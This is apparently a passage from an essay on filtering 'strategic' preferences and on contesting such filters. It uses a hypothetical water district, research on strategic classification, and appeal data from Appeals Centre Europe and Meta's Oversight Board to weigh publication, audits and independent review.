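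Without a published standard, a developer may apply an unpublished one. Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue in *Position*, a workshop paper on AI alignment, that explicit methods can be more transparent and easier to contest than the norms implicit in reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer who claims to follow people's combined preferences in practice follows those of whichever annotators it paid. If those annotators tend to find landowners reasonable and organisers pushy, the model may learn the same tendency, and a tenant would have no published rule to challenge.

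Kazeev and Phan propose training AI systems to meet a fixed standard of competence, factual accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and to disregard values that violate it. They want developers to publish each version with reasons and let affected communities challenge it. The standard would itself filter preferences, and designers would write it. Its advantage is that each part has an outside benchmark. For example, developers can test a model's accuracy against facts. A test for strategic preferences has no comparable benchmark, so publishing it would reveal the designer's judgment but not whether that judgment was right.

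Kazeev and Phan do not test whether people contest explicit standards more successfully. Their argument is still persuasive on the narrower point that someone who wants to challenge a rule needs to know what it is. The silence after the notices in Tanzania suggests that knowing the rule is not enough.

### Gaming a published rule

The main objection to publishing a criterion is that publication tells people how to get round it. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) begins with the finding that pupils from homes with more books do better at school. If a school selected pupils by the number of books at home, parents could fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

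Hardt and colleagues model this as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting people. Contestant sees the rule and may change his features to pass, though this takes money or effort. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features.

Jury can do this by anticipating the response. Suppose parents will buy up to 50 books to get a child in, and the school wants homes that would otherwise have had at least 100. If the school asks for 150, those homes will reach 150 and the others will not try. But a family with 100 books, which the school already wanted, now has to buy 50 more.

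Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best possible accuracy when costs have a fairly simple structure, as with the price of books. For costs in general, they show that even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable under standard assumptions. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that finding a local optimum, roughly a rule that no small change would improve, can also take impractically long in the worst case. This difficulty hardly matters to a district that uses a single score, but it could matter to an AI developer that combines thousands of signals about millions of people.

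Publishing a criterion can deter people from cultivating preferences strategically, which a secret rule cannot do. The lakeside households might not have trained themselves to feel anguish if they had known that the district would discount trained anguish. But publication can also lead people to change the evidence while leaving the preference as it was, for instance by meeting without minutes or collecting testimonials about their childhood love of the lake.

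### When one group can afford the proof

Raising the standard for acceptance works well if everyone finds it equally hard to meet. *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation* (Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan, 2018) studies what happens when one group can change its features more easily than another. Its main example is the SAT, an American university admissions test, for which richer applicants can buy coaching. The paper proves that if the decision-maker must publish one rule for everyone, the errors favour the group with the advantage, because the rule wrongly accepts some of its members and wrongly rejects some members of the other group. This happens even if the decision-maker knows exactly how hard it is for each group to change its features.

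Suppose the district scores each resident from 0 to 10 on evidence that a preference is not strategic, and a documented history raises the score. There are 100 landowners and 100 tenants, and if nobody prepared a file, the scores in each group would be spread evenly. The district wants to keep everyone who would score at least 5 without a file, which is half of each group.

Being counted is worth $100 to each resident. The landowners' association has an archive and a clerk, so an extra point costs a landowner $25. A tenant has to track down old neighbours and take unpaid time off work, which costs $50 a point. A landowner will therefore add up to 4 points and a tenant up to 2. To keep out landowners who start below 5, the district would have to require a score of 9, which would also exclude a tenant who starts at 5 and can reach only 7.

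| Required score | Landowners kept | Landowners wrongly kept | Tenants kept | Tenants wrongly excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 70 | 20 | 50 | 0 |
| 8 | 60 | 10 | 40 | 10 |
| 9 | 50 | 0 | 30 | 20 |

The landowners end up with the larger share whichever score the district chooses, although the groups started out identical. The choice of score only determines whether the district is too lenient towards landowners or too harsh on tenants. It could avoid both errors by requiring 9 from landowners and 7 from tenants, but that would look like a double standard, which publication was supposed to prevent.

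Even when the district requires a score of 7 and wrongly excludes no tenant, tenants who start between 5 and 7 pay an average of $50 to be counted, compared with $25 for landowners with the same starting scores. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (2025) concerns this kind of problem, in which fairness in people's effort can conflict with making the best decisions.

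Hu and colleagues show that a subsidy for the tenants, the obvious remedy, can leave both groups worse off. Suppose the district requires 7 and then pays half of the tenants' costs. Both groups can now add 4 points, so the district can raise the requirement to 9 and classify everyone correctly. But it keeps the same 50 tenants as before, and most of those who start below 9 pay more. Some landowners lose their place and others pay more to keep it, so only the district gains. If the district had required 9 from the start, the same subsidy would have allowed the 20 tenants it was wrongly excluding to qualify.

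The model assumes that the established group can supply proof more easily, but whether it can depends on the evidence the district requires. If the district asked for dated messages between residents, a union that organises by phone could produce thousands, while an elderly landowner might have none. A requirement for a long documented history is more likely to favour the landowners, because a two-year-old union cannot have ten years of records.

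### Making the rule harder to game

One reply is to rely on evidence that is hard for anyone to fake. Hardt and colleagues tested their method on spam from a Brazilian social network. A spammer who removes a malware link to get past a filter also defeats the purpose of the message, so the link is a useful sign of spam. The valley's equivalent might be long use of the water for the purpose a resident claims to value. Landowners can show this because they have meadows to flood, but tenants cannot show years of gardening on plots they have never had. A test that requires the same money or time from everyone can also burden some people more, since a day at the district office is harder on a tenant with two jobs. Once the district publishes such a test, officials have little discretion in applying it, but whoever chooses the test still has a great deal of discretion.

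Another reply is to discount preferences instead of excluding them. In the example above, the district could give each resident a tenth of a vote per point. An extra point would then be worth $10, which is less than it costs either group, so nobody would buy any and each group would have a total weight of 50 votes. A sliding scale helps because it removes the large reward for reaching a cutoff. It would fail if the landowners could buy points for $8, because they would all buy enough to score 10 and would outweigh the tenants by 100 to 50.

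Discounting gives officials back their discretion if they set each weight by judgment. Cutting a tenant's weight from 0.7 to 0.5 is less conspicuous than excluding her, and an auditor would find it harder to call wrong. A published scale limits this problem, though officials still have to assign the scores.

Expiry dates limit how long an error lasts. The district could let every exclusion lapse after three years unless it proves its case again. A wrongly excluded tenant would then not have to do anything to be counted again. The lakeside households could wait for their exclusion to lapse, but they would have to keep reporting anguish for three years without benefiting from the survey.

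The criterion itself could also expire, so the board would have to defend it again. That decision would have to count every resident's preferences, including those the criterion excludes, or the landowners could renew it indefinitely. An automatic expiry date gives officials no extra discretion, but letting them extend an exclusion "where necessary" would.

The district might also publish the definition, threshold and burden of proof but withhold which survey patterns prompt an investigation. Hardt and colleagues warn that secrecy is not a robust solution, because information leaks and outsiders can learn a rule from its results, though they accept that it may sometimes be necessary for accuracy. In the valley, the landowners would probably work out the hidden signs first, since they have sat on the board for decades and could pool what they know about many past decisions.

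Withholding details restores more discretion to officials than any of the other replies. If officials investigated the union's members twice as often as the landowners, the published definition would not reveal it. The yearly figures might, but officials could attribute the difference to signs they were not allowed to disclose.

Random audits are unpredictable but don't let officials choose whom to investigate. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (2026) identifies audit risk as the tool the field has neglected. In the example, suppose the district audits one resident in ten and fines anyone who has padded a file $500. The expected fine is $50, which leaves each resident willing to spend only $50 on padding. Landowners would then add at most 2 points and tenants 1, and errors would fall from 20 to 10. The remaining errors would still favour the landowners, and a $500 fine would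 hurt a tenant more than a landowner.

The district can therefore announce the audit rate and keep only the draw secret. If it also uses hidden signs to choose people for investigation, it should disclose the evidence it uses against them. Otherwise a tenant would know the definition of a strategic preference but not why the district thought hers met it.

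## Contestability: appeals, independent review and their record

A tenant who learns why the district discounted her wish to swim can argue that her preference is not strategic, that the criterion is bad, or that the wrong people are applying it. Most appeal systems allow only the first argument, which is the least useful to a newly organised group.

Suppose the district discounts any preference less than five years old. The tenant appeals, and the reviewer confirms that she came to want the shore only last year and correctly dismisses her appeal under that rule. Every tenant could appeal and lose this way, and the district could truthfully report that it had applied its rule without error. If the criterion were instead based on why she wants the shore, she would have more to argue about, but even if she won, the district could still apply it to her neighbour the next day.

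To challenge the criterion itself, she needs standing, a recognised right to bring the case. The district might hear only complaints about individual decisions. If she has already won her own appeal, the district can reply that the criterion no longer harms her. Tenants who stayed out of the union because they feared being flagged have no decision to appeal. If residents can change the criterion by a vote, but the district filters that vote too, her opinion will not count, a circularity Baum describes. She may have even less chance of challenging the choice of judges if the board appoints them.

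Social media users face similar limits. Appeals Centre Europe is one of the bodies that settle disputes between users and platforms under the EU's Digital Services Act. Its reviewers decide whether a platform followed its own policies (*Transparency Report*, 2026), so a user who thinks a policy is unfair has to complain elsewhere.

The Oversight Board, which reviews decisions by Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Its rulings on individual posts are binding, but its recommendations are not. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 317 recommendations since 2021 and puts 74% of them in a favourable category that includes work in progress and work Meta says it already does. The Board had published evidence of full implementation for only 60, or 19%, and of partial implementation for another 47. Meta declined 46 and omitted or reframed 26.

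Changing a criterion can still achieve a great deal. Meta used to remove posts that applied the Arabic word "shaheed", roughly "martyr", to people it had designated as dangerous, and this led to more removals than any other word. On the Oversight Board's recommendation, Meta began to allow the word where a post showed no signs of violence and did not praise those people. The Board then found a 19.5% rise in widely viewed posts containing the word. It only compared the months before and after the change, so events in the news may explain part of the rise. But an appeal about one post could not have helped people who avoided the word because they expected Meta to remove their posts.

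### Citizens as editors

In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), the philosopher Philip Pettit compares citizens to a newspaper's authors and editors. As authors, they elect representatives who look for policies that serve shared purposes. But elections also let through policies that serve only a majority, or an elite with money and connections. Citizens therefore also need to act as editors, with any person or group able to challenge a decision before an impartial body. The challenger has to argue that the decision lacks support from reasons everyone in the community accepts as relevant.

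This suits the tenants because an editor needs an argument, not a majority. Even if the district leaves their preferences out of the count, they can point out that a five-year rule protects the landowners and that nobody has given another reason for choosing five years. The right to challenge can also help people who never use it, because officials who expect a challenge have a reason to be careful.

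Pettit relies mainly on elections to stop a government from overlooking good policies, and on challenges to stop it from adopting bad ones. This leaves a gap when a filter discounts the tenants, because the district may then overlook public taps. There would be no decision about taps to challenge, so the tenants would need the right to challenge the filter.

Pettit's earlier conference paper, *Two-dimensional Democracy and the International Domain* (2002), gives three conditions for settling challenges by argument. People must share a stock of relevant reasons, the government must be open about what it is doing and why, and people must trust the body that hears the challenge. Published criteria help with openness, but they do not create trust in reviewers picked by a board of landowners.

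Electoral boundaries offer a better model. Pettit notes that many countries have independent commissions draw them because politicians would otherwise be deciding a matter in which they have a stake. A preference filter also helps determine how much influence each group has, so there is a good case for giving control of it to someone other than the board.

Under the appeals condition in Daniels and Sabin's framework, decision-makers should revise a policy in light of new evidence or arguments. People could use this condition to challenge the criterion as well as a single classification, though the silence in the Tanzanian district suggests that a formal opportunity to appeal may do little by itself.

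### Ely's argument as a test

The legal scholar John Hart Ely gave a more specific reason for outside review in *Democracy and Distrust* (1980). He thought American judges should leave most policy to elected politicians but step in when those in power block the channels of political change to stay there, or when a majority persistently disadvantages a minority out of hostility or prejudice. Doerfler and Moyn (2022), in *The Ghost of John Hart Ely*, emphasise that his argument is about who is better placed to decide. Elected politicians have an obvious stake in election rules, while judges with life tenure have less of one.

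Political change often begins when people come to want something new and organise to get it. A filter that discards these new preferences can block change as effectively as a restriction on voting, even if its designers do not want to stay in power.

Ely's argument suggests a two-part test. Does the filter exclude newly organised groups at a higher rate than established ones? If it does, can the designers justify the difference with evidence that does not come from the filter?

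In the earlier example of two groups of 1,000 people, the filter excluded 44% of the new group and 12.5% of the established one. To justify this difference, the designers would have to investigate a random sample of the people they excluded. Replying that the new group's preferences were more recent and better coordinated would only restate the criterion. With 50 people from each group, they should expect to find about 41 wrongful exclusions in the new group's sample and 18 in the established group's, which would be enough to reject the filter. It would pass only if the designers confirmed nearly all the exclusions in both samples and also showed that they had not missed many strategic preferences among the landowners they let through.

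A higher rate of exclusion does not prove bias. *Who Should Set the Standards?* (2025) cites research showing that political conservatives, transgender people and African Americans all experience moderation on social media more often than other users. Biased enforcement could explain this, but so could rules that suit some groups poorly, or differences in how often people break reasonable rules. The second part of the test is meant to distinguish between these explanations.

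The designers would also have to decide which groups to compare. Ely built on a footnote about prejudice against "discrete and insular minorities" in a 1938 Supreme Court decision. Ackerman (1985), in *Beyond Carolene Products*, objects that this phrase reflects an older politics in which some minorities could not vote. He expects the strongest complaints to come increasingly from poor people and victims of sex discrimination as those minorities take a full part in politics. He adds that even a large majority can lack influence if it has difficulty organising. The test should therefore cover tenants even if they make up three-quarters of the valley.

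Ackerman also insists that minorities are supposed to lose votes in a democracy, including votes they care about deeply. If the district counts the tenants fairly and the canal still wins the vote, the tenants have no complaint under this test.

### How often appeals succeed

Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment to test whether appeals make people feel better treated. They showed participants unfavourable moderation decisions and offered different forms of appeal, or none. No form of appeal did more than having none to improve participants' sense of control or their views of the system's fairness, accountability or trustworthiness.

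*AppealMod* (2023), a later study of appeals, points out that the experiment's cases were hypothetical and that nothing participants wrote could change the outcome. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an appeal form alone does not reassure people who lose, but it did not test appeals that could succeed. It also did not measure whether appeals correct errors, which they could do even if everyone disliked the process.

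Vaccaro and colleagues found that participants used their appeals to object to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system, as well as to the decision itself. People evidently want to challenge the criterion and the judge even when the appeal form only has room for their own case.

The best recent figures on outcomes come from Appeals Centre Europe, which made more than 10,200 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In the nearly 3,000 cases where its reviewers saw the disputed content, they disagreed with the platform 59% of the time.

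| Type of dispute | Platform's decision overturned after review |
|---|---|
| Platform left up content that someone had reported | 63% |
| Platform removed a user's content | 52% |
| Platform suspended an account | 35% |

The last figure is based on fewer than 150 decisions, although users had submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspended accounts. Platforms usually failed to provide the content behind a suspension. In such cases, the Centre generally finds for the user by default, without judging the content. These default decisions made up 72% of the total. With them included, users won 88% of the time.

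Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2025) gave an overturn rate of more than three-quarters for the period up to August 2025. That rate is a share of all decisions, whereas the later 59% covers only cases where reviewers saw the content, so the lower figure is not evidence that platforms had improved.

Appeals Centre Europe's decisions are not binding, so users who won did not necessarily get anything. Three civil society organisations received more than 1,000 decisions on posts they had reported, and reviewers found against the platforms in 68% of those cases. The Centre knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out. A binding default ruling would put more pressure on the water district. If officials withheld a tenant's file, her preference would count, so they would have a strong reason to produce it.

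The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024 and issued 65 decisions, about one for every 8,600 appeals. The report gives no overall reversal rate, and one would be hard to interpret because it would partly measure which cases the Board picked and how often Meta conceded. Thirty-one of the decisions were summary decisions, which the Board issues only when Meta reverses its original decision after the Board has selected the case (*Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*).

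### What reversal rates leave out

A 59% reversal rate could overstate or understate how often platforms get decisions wrong. People are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case, so appealed decisions are probably worse than average, but many people with excellent cases never appeal. Comparing the reversal rates of two groups does not help much.

The same two groups of 1,000 can show why, if we assume that reviewers always reach the right answer. In the established group, 60% of the people the district wrongly excluded decide to appeal. In the new group, only 10% do, because the others lack time or do not expect to win. In both groups, 20% of the people the district rightly excluded also appeal.

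| | Established group | New group |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful exclusions | 45 | 360 |
| Successful appeals | 27 | 36 |
| Unsuccessful appeals | 16 | 16 |
| Reversal rate | 63% | 69% |
| Wrongful exclusions that remain | 18 | 324 |

After the appeals, 324 members of the new group remain wrongly excluded, compared with 18 in the established group, although the reversal rates are similar and the new group seems to do slightly better. The split between the groups was 61 to 39 before the appeals and is 60 to 40 afterwards. It changed so little, even with perfect reviewers, because few of the new group's wrongly excluded members appealed. If 60% of them had appealed, as in the established group, the split would have been 54 to 46.

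Users in the United States and Canada submitted 33% of the cases appealed to Meta's Oversight Board in 2024. Users in Central and South Asia submitted 7%, although that region has several times as many people, and users in Sub-Saharan Africa submitted 3%. The gap might reflect how many people use Meta's platforms in each region, or how often Meta removes their posts. A researcher would need the number of removals in each region to find out whether users with similar complaints are equally likely to appeal.

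Appeals Centre Europe is free for users, but they must fill in the form in one of seven languages, and a decision takes 65 days on average. Interviews in *‘Dysfunctional’ appeals and failures of algorithmic justice* describe significant barriers for transgender people and sex workers who tried to recover accounts through Instagram's and TikTok's own appeals. Interviews with people who lost their accounts cannot show how common these barriers are, but they suggest that the people a system misjudges may also find its appeals hardest to use.

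*AppealMod* describes a system that deliberately makes people complete extra steps before they reach a human moderator, which saves moderators work. Similar steps in the valley would deter frivolous appeals, but the landowners' clerk could complete them for every member in an afternoon.

Letting people challenge the inclusion of someone else's preference would carry a further risk. Users can ask the Appeals Centre to find that a platform should have removed another person's post, and 39% of eligible disputes are of this kind. If the district allowed similar challenges, the landowners' association could contest every tenant's preference, and each tenant would have to defend their own. Random audits would be a safer way to find wrongly included preferences.

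### Reviewers and their own discretion

An appeal also hands the decision to another person who must draw the same difficult line. Doerfler and Moyn make this objection to Ely, arguing that the Supreme Court repeatedly struck down laws Congress had passed to protect people's rights and that judges did little to stop gerrymandering. Judges have ideological allies even if they have no seat to defend, and people disagree ideologically about which arrangements are more democratic. Courts may even help those in power by frustrating popular movements to unseat them.

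Doerfler and Moyn would leave such problems to democratic politics. But in a note they acknowledge the difficulty of a society where only men vote and must decide whether to include women. If the filter applies to votes about the filter, the tenants are in the same position as those women.

A second judge who is no wiser than the first can still reduce errors if the two make different mistakes. Suppose the designer wrongly flags 40% of the new group's non-strategic members, and a reviewer working independently would also wrongly flag 40%. If the district excludes only people whom both of them flag, the rate of wrongful exclusion falls to 16%, though together they catch only 64% of strategic preferences, where each would catch 80% alone. But if the reviewer reads the same minutes with the same suspicion of organisers, she will confirm most of the designer's mistakes. To be independent, a reviewer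 therefore needs a different outlook and, if possible, different evidence, as well as a separate office.

Meta funds the Oversight Board through an irrevocable trust, to which it added $30 million in 2024. The trust makes it harder for Meta to punish the Board for a particular ruling, though the Board will eventually need more money. The district could similarly set its reviewers' budget several years in advance. It could also let the landowners, tenants and lakeside households each nominate some of the reviewers.

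Choosing reviewers by lot would stop the board from packing the panel. The draw should include residents whose preferences the filter excludes, or it will repeat the filter's bias. But if a new movement makes up 5% of a large population, a random panel of 12 has a 54% chance of including none of its members. Pettit describes a larger alternative, James Fishkin's deliberative opinion poll, in which a random sample of perhaps 300 people meet to learn about an issue and discuss it before giving their views. Such a sample would include about 15 members of the movement. It could decide whether to keep the criterion, though it could not hear hundreds of individual appeals.

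People may not trust a jury chosen by lottery, however. In a survey experiment, *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes* (2022) found that Facebook users considered panels of experts more legitimate than juries of ordinary users. The experiment measured trust, not accuracy, and moderating posts differs from judging neighbours' motives. Still, the result is a reason to let experts explain the evidence to a jury, even if the experts do not vote.

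### Review without an individual appeal

Group complaints would spare each tenant from having to prepare her own case. The three organisations that brought the hate-speech disputes to Appeals Centre Europe account for more than a third of all the decisions its reviewers made after seeing the content. One of them, the Slovak association digiQ, won 84% of its reviewed cases, most of them about posts in Slovak that automated systems had missed or platforms had not assessed. The organisations also used their cases to document patterns for regulators, although the Centre rules only on individual disputes.

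A union could do the same for its members, perhaps even if it were only two years old. But a district that looks for coordination might treat 35 similar complaints as further evidence of strategy. The district would have to promise not to use appeals as evidence against the people who bring them, and it should let a union challenge the criterion directly.

People who belong to no organisation need someone else to act for them. In the design workshops reported in *Contestability for Content Moderation* (2021), one of the main proposals from communities that had experienced problems with moderation was to add representation to appeals. Pettit's lecture notes (2024) also include independent organisations, inspectorates and citizens' assemblies among the bodies that can protest on the public's behalf. The district could pay an advocate to bring cases for residents who had not complained, including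 those who had avoided the union. The board should not decide whether to reappoint her, since her most useful cases would be the ones that embarrass it.

Automatic audits do the most to help people who never appeal, because no tenant has to take a day off work to start one. The audits would apply Ely's test every year. Auditors would compare exclusion rates across groups and investigate random samples of each group's excluded and retained members. If they found that wrongful exclusions were much more common among new groups, the criterion would lapse unless the district could justify it to the independent panel.

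Auditors would still have some discretion over which groups to compare and what counts as a wrongful exclusion. They would need the authority to suspend a criterion, because the district could ignore an advisory report.

None of these reviews can restore a preference that the district has deleted. The district should therefore keep excluded answers and store the names separately, so that a hostile neighbour cannot find out whose answers were excluded. It could calculate the result with and without the filter. If the canal wins both times, the exclusions have not changed the decision, and reviewers can examine them at the usual pace. If the public taps would win without the filter, the district should settle the disputed cases before it spends the money.

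The alternative is to count everyone's preference until any appeal is over. This protects tenants from being wrongly excluded during a long review, but it gives every lakeside household a reason to appeal, however weak its case. A short deadline for the reviewers would limit what a household gains by appealing.

Keeping the records allows a decision to be formally reversed, but does not undo its effects. A developer that restored excluded preferences to its data would still have to retrain the AI system to change its behaviour. In the valley, 65 days is most of a summer, and a successful appeal will not recover the money once the district has poured the concrete for the canal.
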